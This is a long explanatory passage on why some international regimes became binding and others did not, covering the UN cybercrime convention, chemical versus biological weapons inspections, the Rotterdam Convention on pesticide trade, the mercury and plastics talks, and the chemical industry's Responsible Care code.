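The next expert group failed to agree in 2017, partly over how the laws of war apply to cyber operations. In 2018 the General Assembly created two groups on the same subject, one proposed by Russia and open to every state, and a smaller expert group proposed by the United States. Despite this split, both groups reaffirmed the 2015 norms in 2021. A single successor group ended in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, to continue the discussions. It works by consensus, so Russia can keep proposing a treaty there,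 but Western governments can block it.

In a statement annexed to the expert group's report, a participant named Hill proposed making the norms binding through the ITU by replacing the security article of the 2012 regulations with a long list of duties. Ten of these duties closely follow the 2015 norms, with "should" changed to an obligation. The list leaves out the norm on respecting human rights online. The proposal would also require states to ensure that AI systems do not have full autonomous control of critical parts of the international telecommunication network. The group did not agree on any revision.

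### The cybercrime convention

States did agree on a binding text about crime. Many already belonged to the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, had opened for signature in 2001. Russia had refused to join, objecting to a clause that lets police obtain some data stored abroad without asking the government there. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations on a Russian proposal for a UN treaty. The United States and the EU's members voted against it but took part in the talks.

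The UN Convention against Cybercrime requires its parties to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers, online fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material. They must also help each other obtain electronic evidence, including for serious offences that involve no hacking, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Human rights groups and large technology companies still think that the duty to share evidence is too broad and will help governments pursue their critics.

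Near the end of the talks on the UN cybercrime convention, Iran tried to delete a human rights safeguard and lost the vote 102 to 23. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. The EU, Russia and China were among the 72 signatories when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It will take effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification.

A treaty on crime was easier to reach because it mainly restricts people other than the governments writing it. Most governments already punish hacking and fraud, and each gains from access to evidence held abroad. Negotiators also dropped most proposed offences based on the content of speech, such as extremism, and kept ones that nearly every government condemns.

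A binding rule on cyberattacks would restrict the negotiators' own armies and spy agencies. Both work in secret, and inspectors cannot count cyber weapons as easily as missiles, so a government that obeyed the rule would have trouble knowing whether its rivals did.

The obstacle to a treaty on running the internet is the existing arrangement, not secrecy. The United States and its allies preferred that arrangement, and it worked without new treaty rules. A treaty would have given more influence to governments that wanted to change the arrangement, so the United States lost little by walking out of the talks in Dubai.

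Competition between forums explains some of this, but not the original softening of the rules, since telephone traffic had begun leaving the ITU's system long before 2012. Competition mainly kept states from writing new binding rules for that traffic. On cybercrime, it instead helped produce a binding treaty. Russia took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where it had the votes to begin negotiations, and its opponents joined in, probably because they would rather limit a treaty than leave others to write it. The United States helped write the convention and let it pass but did not sign it in Hanoi, much as it did with the Moon Agreement. American companies hold much of the evidence that foreign police want, so the convention will be much less useful if the United States stays out.

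## Why chemical weapons got inspections and biological weapons did not

For most of the twentieth century, diplomats treated poison gas and germ weapons as one subject. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war but let states keep making them. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, because few armies thought them useful and a ban looked easier to get. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) followed in 1972, while the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took until 1993. Both treaties oblige their members to give up a whole class of weapon, but only the CWC has inspectors. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the two treaties rank about the same on obligation, but the CWC ranks much higher on delegation.

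### A ban nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate because the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors in the early 1970s, and the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, thought it had little to lose from a ban it couldn't verify. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia made the only formal complaint, in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for an investigation, three members voted against and ten abstained.

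The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit to the programme until 1992.

### How the chemical inspections work

Both treaties define a weapon by its purpose. A member may hold a toxin or a poisonous chemical only for peaceful uses, and only in types and quantities that fit those uses. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a report by Richard Guthrie, points out that the criterion's great advantage is that it covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. Its drawback is that inspectors can't see what a member intends to do with a substance.

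The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty kept the criterion and added lists, called schedules, that sort chemicals by their danger and commercial use. Each year governments collect figures from their companies and declare them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague.

| Category | Example | Yearly amount that a site must declare | Yearly amount that opens it to routine inspection |
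|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with almost no other use | Sarin | Over 100 grams in a research laboratory | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2: some industrial use | Thiodiglycol, for inks and for mustard gas | Over 1 tonne (less for a few very toxic chemicals) | Over 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, for plastics | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many solvents | Over 200 tonnes (30 for some types) | Over 200 tonnes |

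An ink maker that uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has to report the amount but gets no routine visits. If it uses twelve tonnes, inspectors can arrive on 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. They compare purchases with stocks and sales, look for equipment that an ink maker wouldn't need, and may take samples. A tonne of thiodiglycol makes more than a tonne of mustard gas, so a plant that can't account for several tonnes has to explain the shortfall.

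The thresholds spare small firms and suit the threat the negotiators had in mind, armies that need hundreds of tonnes of gas. They do little against terrorists. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a few kilograms of impure sarin.

The treaty allows challenge inspections to look for hidden sites. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member can't refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and limit which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

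No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that asks for one risks looking foolish if inspectors find nothing, and it invites a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

The rest of the record is mixed. Members destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons under inspection, and the United States finished last, in 2023. But Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, counts thousands of deaths from chemical weapons since 1993. That figure slightly overstates the treaty's failures, because the treaty took effect in 1997 and Syria joined only in 2013, after its deadliest sarin attack. But Syria kept using chemical weapons as a member. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports British sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Novichok nerve agent used in England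 in 2018 and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia had declared its last chemical weapons destroyed in 2017. Routine inspections at commercial plants were unlikely to find a small state laboratory.

### Why American chemical makers agreed

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the industry's main American trade body, backed the treaty from the 1980s and also ran its own voluntary safety code. Its members needed to repair their reputations because a gas leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and Western firms had sold Iraq ingredients for the gas it used against Iran and the Kurds.

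Governments also tested the chemical weapons rules before adopting them. From the late 1980s they ran trial inspections at working plants in the United States and elsewhere, and company experts met the negotiators in Geneva. An inspector checking whether a plant makes nerve agent has to see the vessels, pipework and accounts, but rarely needs to know the catalyst, temperature or yield that gives the firm its competitive edge.

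The final text of the Chemical Weapons Convention has many protections for confidential information. Inspectors may collect only the information they need, and companies can insist that the most sensitive papers stay on site. A commission drawn from member states settles disputes over leaks. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the confidentiality policy as essential because the inspections are so intrusive.

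Staying out would also have cost money, because the treaty bans members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The association warned that American firms could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't ratify. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Congress then passed a law that bars samples from leaving the country for analysis and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, so the American version of the regime is weaker than the treaty.

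### The biological protocol

After the Soviet admission and the discovery of a secret programme in Iraq, most BWC members wanted a way to check compliance. Government experts reviewed 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could help. A body called the Ad Hoc Group began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995.

Declarations were central to the proposed protocol from early on. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have made each member file one within 60 days of the protocol taking effect, though even that number had not yet been agreed. By March 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. Members would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine plants, and many other sites that worked with listed pathogens or had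 large fermenters. A new organisation would have sent small teams on short, pre-announced visits to declared sites chosen at random. It could also have asked a member to clarify a doubtful declaration, and investigated a suspect site if a majority of its executive council agreed.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that redrafting could not fix it. He argued that the protocol would not help verify compliance or deter a country that wanted weapons, and that it would expose American biodefence work and companies' confidential information. The United States also feared for its export controls, which some developing countries hoped to loosen through the protocol. That December it tried to end the group's mandate.

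The American drug industry had opposed random visits throughout. Its trade association, PhRMA, would accept investigations of specific allegations, with strong safeguards, but not routine access. A drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe in its fermenter, and anyone who gets a live sample can grow more of it. Companies also worried that the public would hear "weapons inspectors" and stop trusting their vaccines.

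Britain and several other countries had run practice visits at biological plants and reported that firms could protect their secrets. American industry never went through a comparable programme, and it faced no serious loss of trade if the protocol failed. Practice inspections and the threat of lost trade had both helped persuade chemical makers to accept inspections.

Defenders of the protocol also complained that the United States had spent years asking for fewer and less intrusive visits, then rejected the text partly because its checks were weak. This is a fair criticism of American conduct, but the text could still have been too weak.

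### Would it have caught a violator?

The best argument for the American view is that biological weapons can kill in much smaller quantities than chemical ones. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that a tonne of sarin released over Washington on a calm, clear night would kill 3,000 to 8,000 people, while a tenth as much anthrax would kill one to three million. A state needs no large stockpile, because it can keep a vial and grow more when needed. The fermenter that makes a vaccine or an animal feed additive can also make a weapon, and staff can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. Inspectors can check for diverted thiodiglycol by counting what goes in and out, but that method is of little use for something that multiplies.

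Supporters replied that a serious military programme needs much more than a vial, including production plants, drying equipment, test animals and staff. British and American experts who visited Soviet institutes in 1991 left convinced that the Soviet programme was offensive, despite their hosts' efforts to hide it. Supporters also argued that a false declaration would itself be a violation, and easier to prove than an intention to make weapons.

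Iraq is the most useful case, and both sides of the debate over inspections can cite it. UN inspectors arrived in 1991 with powers far beyond anything in the protocol. They suspected that the Al Hakam plant, which Iraq called an animal feed factory, was making biological agents, but for four years they couldn't prove it. Import records finally showed that Iraq had bought tonnes more growth medium, the food for bacteria, than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted to producing anthrax and botulinum toxin in July 1995.

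On this evidence, the protocol's short visits would probably not have caught a careful violator on their own. They would have made it harder to hide a large programme inside declared sites and given intelligence agencies something to check their own information against. Whether those benefits outweighed the drawbacks depended on how much a government valued partial assurance, and the Bush administration valued it very little.

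### What inspectors need

The Bush administration's general dislike of treaties, which also showed when it abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, explains part of the contrast. The consensus rule explains part of it too, because it let one government end the talks. But the chemical treaty came out of the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, and a Senate with a Republican majority approved it. The Clinton administration, which favoured a biological protocol in principle, had also resisted random visits.

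The more lasting difference is that inspectors could measure tonnages of chemicals, and the companies that owned the chemicals could tolerate the inspections. When a technology has both peaceful and hostile uses, a binding rule is hard to enforce unless outsiders can measure something on terms the industry will accept. Proposals to cap the computing power used to train AI models, such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), are attempts to find a similar quantity to measure.

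States can adopt a ban without any checks on compliance, as they did in 1972, if they don't much want the weapon. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the BWC with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators feared. That is plausible, but the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the fact that most armies found the weapons unattractive.

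### Voluntary reports and national laws

Since 1986 BWC members have agreed to file yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. Governments treat this as a political commitment, and members face no penalty for not filing. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The 2024 figure followed years of steady growth and equals about 60 per cent of the 189 members the BWC had by August 2025.

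More reports would not amount to verification. The reports lack the detail needed to judge compliance, and members last revised the forms in 2011. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also question the reports' accuracy and point to a shortage of analysis and restricted access to many of them. The Soviet Union filed reports from the first round in 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

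After rejecting the protocol, the United States argued for national measures instead. Members spent 2003 to 2005 discussing criminal laws, the security of dangerous pathogens and codes of conduct for scientists. Some of these measures became binding within countries. In 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, Congress required American laboratories holding listed pathogens to register. In 2004 the Security Council obliged every state to outlaw biological weapons work by terrorists and other private groups. These laws restrain scientists and criminals but not governments that break the treaty.

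### The working group in 2026

The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the BWC, including by "possible legally-binding measures". The group works by consensus, and its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to CBW Events, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report by late August, but all of it is provisional until they adopt the whole report.

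The remaining text includes old disputes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) highlights export controls, where some states want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to refuse a sale. Russia and Iran have raised the most persistent objections. Relations among members are also strained. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that they could not agree on that meeting's programme of work or rules of procedure.

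The American position has partly shifted since 2001. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. In Geneva in February 2026 his delegates wanted to confine verification talks to the treaty's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many other delegates objected, because the treaty also bans helping someone else to get them. In August the Americans questioned the words "legally-binding". The same week, delegates accepted a Dutch compromise on the agenda for verification talks. According to a UN transcript, the agenda covers prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and delivery equipment.

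Even complete agreement in December would not create inspections. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes another group, open to all members, to work on verification and report by the review conference after next, due around 2032. That group would consider on-site checks, mandatory declarations and the protection of company secrets, much the same list as in the 1990s. The draft also encourages members to test possible checks with industry first.

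## How voluntary pesticide and chemical trade rules became a treaty

The chemical weapons treaty covers trade in a few substances that armies could misuse, but far larger quantities of dangerous chemicals cross borders legally as pesticides and industrial materials. In the 1970s a company that lost the right to sell a pesticide at home could usually keep selling it abroad, and no international rule required anyone to warn the buyer's government. Many buyers were in poor countries where farm workers had no protective clothing and the agriculture ministry had few specialists who could judge the risk.

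The international response was a procedure called prior informed consent. Under this procedure, an exporter may ship a listed hazardous chemical to a country only if that country's government knows about the danger and has agreed to accept it. The procedure was voluntary from 1989 and became binding in 2004, when the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 took effect. Few codes have become treaties so directly, so this is one of the best examples supporting the view that soft law can be a step toward hard law.

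### One shipment under each set of rules

Suppose a company wants to export ten tonnes of dinoseb, a weedkiller that the United States banned in 1986 because it could cause birth defects.

Under the voluntary scheme in 1995, the process began well before the shipment, when governments that had banned or severely restricted a chemical reported this to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which ran the scheme together. FAO and UNEP then sent a designated office in each participating country a "decision guidance document" summarising the hazards and the reasons for the bans. The importing government could reply that it would accept dinoseb, refuse it, or accept it under conditions. FAO and UNEP circulated the replies, and exporting governments were asked to make their companies respect them.

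A company that shipped dinoseb to a country that had refused it broke no international rule and, in many exporting countries, no law. Customs officers at the port of arrival could turn the drums away only if their own law banned dinoseb and they could recognise it under its trade name.

The first steps are much the same under the text of the Rotterdam Convention. The importing government gets its guidance document and has nine months to reply. The main difference is that, within six months of learning about a refusal, the exporting state must have laws or administrative measures that stop its companies from shipping the chemical. A company that ships it anyway risks a penalty at home, where officials are usually better equipped to catch it than those at the port of arrival. If the importing country accepts dinoseb, the exporter has to label the drums, send the buyer a safety data sheet, and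 put the chemical's customs code on the shipping papers.

The importing country also has a new duty. A government that refuses dinoseb from one country must refuse it from every country and stop its own factories from making it for local use. Otherwise, governments could use safety as an excuse to protect a domestic producer.

Neither set of rules bans anything. A government that wants dinoseb can have it, so how well the procedure works depends on the importing government's decision. *Regulating Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (Krueger, 1996) questions how much "consent" means under a similar rule for toxic waste when the importing country lacks the money or staff to assess what it is accepting. Some governments never reply. The treaty then generally forbids the shipment unless the country has registered the chemical or already uses it, but this protection lapses after a year.

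### Pressure from importing countries

The idea predates both schemes. In 1977 UNEP's governing council affirmed that countries should not export hazardous chemicals without the knowledge and consent of authorities in the importing country. According to Krueger, the phrase "prior informed consent" came from David Bull of the charity Oxfam. PesticideInfo's *International Treaties & Controls*, a campaigners' account, describes how farmers, workers and communities in importing countries began organising against dangerous pesticides in the early 1980s.

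Campaigners in rich countries also argued that pesticides banned at home could come back as residues on imported fruit and coffee, which they called the "circle of poison". Reynolds (1997), in *International Pesticide Trade*, lists this risk among the reasons for stricter regulation. It gave American and European consumers a personal interest in a rule that mainly protected people in other countries.

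In 1985 the FAO adopted its International Code of Conduct on the Distribution and Use of Pesticides, a voluntary text for governments and the pesticide industry. The FAO had begun drafting it before the gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984, although the political scientist Peter Hough says the leak inspired it. The leak did make the subject more urgent. Earlier drafts included a provision on importing countries' consent, but negotiators removed it because exporting governments objected. UNEP's London Guidelines of 1987 also provided for exchanging information but not for consent.

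Developing countries kept asking for a consent requirement, and the FAO's members endorsed the principle in late 1987. The FAO and UNEP both added it to their voluntary texts in 1989. UNEP did so in May, two months after states had adopted a binding consent rule for hazardous waste in the Basel Convention.

Rules on hazardous waste went from guidelines to a treaty in about two years, while rules on chemicals took nine years from the first consent procedure. Newspapers had reported on ships carrying toxic cargoes from port to port and on Italian waste dumped in a Nigerian farmer's yard. African governments wanted to end the waste trade altogether. Agreement on pesticides was harder because the developing countries that feared them also needed them to protect crops and kill mosquitoes.

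The next push came from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The Rio text asked states to implement the procedure fully by 2000, "including possible mandatory applications" of the voluntary rules, according to *Summary report, 26–30 May 1997* (1997) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service on environmental talks. The Rotterdam Convention secretariat's official history puts it more strongly, saying that governments called for a legally binding instrument by 2000. The FAO's council authorised work on a treaty in November 1994, and UNEP's in May 1995. Negotiations began in March 1996 and ended two years later in Brussels, and states signed the treaty in Rotterdam on 10 September 1998.

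### What governments learned from the voluntary years

In a chapter of *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998), David Victor described the voluntary scheme's development as "learning by doing". In 1989 nobody knew which bans should count, how much information a small ministry needed to make a decision, or how many governments would reply. Negotiators of a binding text would have had to settle such questions first. Because the scheme was voluntary, its negotiators could start with rough answers and let a joint group of experts correct them, with companies and campaigners taking part.

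In one basic correction, officials had to separate products that companies had withdrawn for health reasons from those withdrawn because they no longer sold well. The list also began with chemicals that governments had banned, mostly in rich countries, so it missed some pesticides that a trained worker with a mask and gloves could use safely but that were poisoning farmers who had neither. The experts therefore added a category for severely hazardous formulations, and the treaty kept it. A developing country can now propose such a product for the list because it causes harm under local conditions, even if no government has banned it.

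Victor warned that gaps in the data made it hard to say with confidence how well the scheme had worked. The book's general conclusion is more favorable to voluntary agreements than many lawyers' would be. Governments often make clearer and more ambitious promises when those promises aren't binding, because they have less reason to protect themselves in the drafting.

After signing the treaty, governments ran its procedure voluntarily from 1998, before it took effect, and over 170 countries named national authorities to operate it. The treaty became binding on its members on 24 February 2004, and the voluntary version ended exactly two years later, according to GRID-Arendal's *The Rotterdam Convention*.

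This overlap affects how to interpret the best comparison of the two schemes, Krueger (2000), in *Information in International Environmental Governance*. It concludes that the legally binding procedure made governments' exchange of information clearer and more transparent. But in 2000 the procedure was not yet binding on anyone, so the improvement must have come from better drafting and organisation, or perhaps from the expectation that the rules would soon be law. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, it is better evidence for precision than for obligation. Krueger also explains why nobody should expect fewer poisonings as proof that the procedure works, since it is meant to improve decisions and many other things affect how often people get hurt.

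### Why exporters agreed

Industry at first resisted prior informed consent. In 1986, according to Krueger's earlier paper, American companies called it "inherently impractical, burdensome, and bureaucratic". Within a few years the pesticide makers' main trade association had accepted it and made respect for the FAO code a condition of membership.

The alternative to a consent rule was getting worse for pesticide companies. In 1990 and 1991 the US Congress considered bills that would have banned exports of many pesticides that Americans could not use at home. A consent rule was stricter than a duty to notify the buyer but less strict than an export ban, because companies could still sell wherever a government agreed. Many of the listed chemicals were also old, off-patent products with falling sales, so large companies with newer products had little to lose.

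European exporters had a further reason to support a treaty. A 1992 European Community regulation already required them to respect importing countries' decisions under the voluntary scheme, and a treaty would extend that requirement to some of their competitors elsewhere.

By 1996 exporters also knew that the procedure cost them little, mostly in paperwork and a few lost sales. Chemical makers had learned the cost of weapons inspections in a similar way, through trial inspections.

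The treaty made only part of the FAO code binding. As Hough notes, it gave legal force to Article 9, which covers information exchange and consent. Others of the code's twelve articles, such as those on advertising, packaging and training, remained voluntary, and the FAO has revised the code since. The United States, a major exporter, signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

### Who can keep a chemical off the list

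A chemical normally qualifies for the treaty's list after countries in two different regions have banned or severely restricted it. A committee of government-appointed experts checks the evidence and recommends listing. The conference of the parties then has to agree by consensus, so a single party can block the listing.

Under the voluntary scheme, one country's ban could be enough to put a chemical forward, and no conference had to approve the chemical unanimously. Making the rules binding gave exporting states a reason to insist on a veto, because each new listing now creates legal duties for them. As a result, states can't escape the treaty as easily as they could the code, but adding chemicals is also more difficult.

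Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the clearest example. It causes cancer, and builders in many developing countries still use it in roofing sheets and pipes. The treaty already lists the other five kinds of asbestos. Members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met every criterion for listing, but a few of them have blocked it ever since. In 2011 the objectors included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Canada later closed its mines, banned asbestos and stopped objecting, but other members continued to object. In 2023 the objectors were Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan, according to the anti-asbestos campaigner Laurie Kazan-Allen in *UN Convention Defiled*.

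Members made the most recent listing decisions at the conference in Geneva in April and May 2025. They added the insecticide carbosulfan and a concentrated formulation of fenthion, another insecticide, but could not agree on eight other products. The table shows the opposition that Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) recorded.

| Not listed in 2025 | Main use | Opposed by |
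|---|---|---|
| Acetochlor | Weedkiller | Several states |
| Chlorpyrifos | Insecticide | Russia |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Building materials | Six states |
| Iprodione | Fungicide | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran |
| Mercury | Small-scale gold mining and industry | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia |
| Methyl bromide | Fumigant | Russia, Iran; India had reservations |
| Paraquat | Weedkiller | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela |
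| Paraquat dichloride formulations | Weedkiller | The same five and Guyana |

The treaty has 167 parties, so these are small minorities. Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency* quotes a Kenyan campaigner who said this was the sixth conference to block paraquat dichloride. All eight are due to come up again at the next conference, provisionally set for Panama City in April 2027.

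Governments can go on buying a chemical after the treaty lists it, but objectors argue that listing does more than trigger the consent procedure. Guidelines under the FAO's voluntary code use the treaty's list as one test of whether a pesticide is "highly hazardous", and several developing countries said that private certification schemes then shut out crops grown with it. Observers at the 2025 meeting replied that the major certifiers already treated the disputed chemicals as hazardous, whether or not they were listed. If the observers are right, blocking a listing doesn't protect farmers who export, and mainly keeps a warning from reaching importing governments. Fear of losing exports still affects votes, though, and this is an unusual case of a voluntary code making a treaty harder to expand.

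The veto seems especially strange for chlorpyrifos because, at the same two-week session, members of the Stockholm Convention, a separate treaty on long-lasting pollutants, agreed to eliminate its production and use. They could do so partly because that treaty allows temporary exemptions, and negotiators wrote many for chlorpyrifos. The treaty also allows a vote when consensus fails. Negotiators have little to offer objectors in exchange for their consent under the Rotterdam procedure, since it already leaves each importing country free to decide whether to accept a chemical.

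Members have tried to get around the veto. A 2017 proposal would have allowed listing by a three-quarters vote, but a few governments blocked that too, according to the trade-union magazine Hazards. In 2019 members voted to create a committee to deal with poor compliance. They could do this by vote because the treaty allows amendments to its text by a three-quarters majority, though additions to the list need consensus. In 2023 supporters of reform tried the same route to create a second list for chemicals that members could not agree to add to the first. It would have bound only the states that ratified it, but the vote fell just short.

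The veto has slowed the treaty, but its list still grew from 27 chemicals in 1998 to 56 by the time of the 2025 conference, mostly ones that no exporter was determined to defend. Governments can also set stricter rules on their own. The European Union, for instance, requires its exporters to get explicit consent for many chemicals that the treaty doesn't list.

### Mercury, chemicals in general and plastics

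Three other efforts to control dangerous materials began in similar circumstances and ended differently. Mercury is the closest to the pesticide case. It travels around the world through the air and builds up in fish, and a UNEP assessment established in 2002 that it was a global problem. The European Union wanted a treaty, but the United States under President George W. Bush preferred voluntary partnerships, in which governments, companies and other groups worked to reduce particular uses of mercury. UNEP set these up from 2005.

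In February 2009, a few weeks after President Obama took office, the American delegation told UNEP's governing council that it now supported a mercury treaty. China and India dropped their objections within days, and the council agreed to open negotiations. In 2013 states adopted the Minamata Convention, named after the Japanese city where a factory's mercury waste poisoned thousands of people, and it took effect in 2017. Members must not open new mercury mines, must phase out many products that contain mercury, and may export the metal only with the importing country's written consent.

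The partnerships gave participants practice, and the science hardly changed between 2005 and 2009, but the United States, a powerful objector, changed its position. The shift required little of the United States because Congress had already passed a law in 2008 banning exports of mercury metal starting in 2013. The European Union also adopted an export ban in 2008. As with the European pesticide rules of 1992, exporters already bound at home had good reason to want their competitors bound too.

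In 2025 some governments argued that listing mercury under the Rotterdam Convention was unnecessary because the Minamata Convention's trade rules were enough.

For chemicals in general, states have chosen a voluntary framework twice. In 2006 governments, companies and campaign groups adopted the Strategic Approach to International Chemicals Management. Its goal was to minimise, by 2020, the serious harm that making and using chemicals does to health and the environment. A study from the Ecologic Institute, a Berlin think tank, concluded that a policy framework alone could not achieve this and some elements needed to be binding. The world missed the goal. In September 2023 delegates in Bonn replaced the scheme with the Global Framework on Chemicals, which has 28 targets and is also voluntary. One target is to phase out highly hazardous pesticides in farming by 2035, only where the risks remain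 unmanaged and safer alternatives exist.

So a voluntary scheme that failed did not lead to a binding one. The subject may be too broad for a single treaty, since tens of thousands of chemicals are on the market and "sound management" covers everything from factory ventilation to landfill. The pesticide negotiators could write a rule because they were regulating one transaction, the shipment of products on a list. States have negotiated separate treaties for equally specific problems, such as mercury and long-lasting pollutants.

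Talks on plastics aimed for a legally binding treaty from the start. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which succeeded UNEP's governing council, asked negotiators to finish the treaty by the end of 2024. They missed the deadline, and talks in Geneva collapsed in August 2025. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production and would rather deal with waste, which the European Union says is not enough.

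The new chair of the talks, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano, told reporters in October 2026 that a deal was possible at the next session, in Nairobi in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). His latest negotiating paper has a new article on what the treaty should cover. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported on 5 December that the article includes optional wording that would leave out plastic production. Environmental groups say it favours the industry, and they made a similar complaint about a paper in August, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). Cordano answers that everybody has to be able to accept the final text.

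States have already agreed on one binding rule for plastics. In 2019 the members of the Basel Convention extended its consent procedure to many kinds of plastic waste, starting in 2021. The rule lets an importing country refuse a shipment of dirty plastic, but it doesn't require any government to limit its own factories' production. A production limit would fall on the oil and plastics industries of the states that oppose it, and those states have no equivalent of the American mercury law to make the limit easier to accept.

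## When an industry code holds off legislation

Pesticide makers accepted a consent rule partly because Congress was considering export bans that would have cost them more. Companies can also act earlier and write their own code to try to prevent a law. The most closely studied attempt is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. Researchers can check its effects because American plants must report the toxic chemicals they release.

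### What Responsible Care required

Canada's chemical producers adopted Responsible Care in 1985, the year after the Bhopal gas leak. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in the United States in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls also found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for careless firms' accidents.

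The association made the code a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six sets of management practices, with more than 100 practices on subjects such as pollution, process safety, distribution and dealing with neighbours. The code required companies to take certain actions but not to achieve particular results. The pollution section required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper.

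Each company graded itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. According to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, there was no deadline at first, and only a consultant hired to add up the results knew each company's results. From 1994 members could invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to check their management systems, and about half had done so by July 2000. By then the association had not expelled anyone for falling short, though some firms reportedly resigned under pressure. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". American antitrust law was part of the reason, since it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

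The association was fairly open that avoiding government intervention was one reason for the code, and it argued that companies could cut pollution more cheaply without new rules (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). The researcher Michael Givel, drawing on the association's confidential documents, gives a harsher account and calls the code a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant, reportedly cited the code as a reason not to adopt stricter environmental practices.

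### When volunteering costs less than a fight

Companies usually try to stop a law by lobbying legislators. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) analyzes when they can stop it by regulating themselves enough to satisfy the citizens who would demand it.

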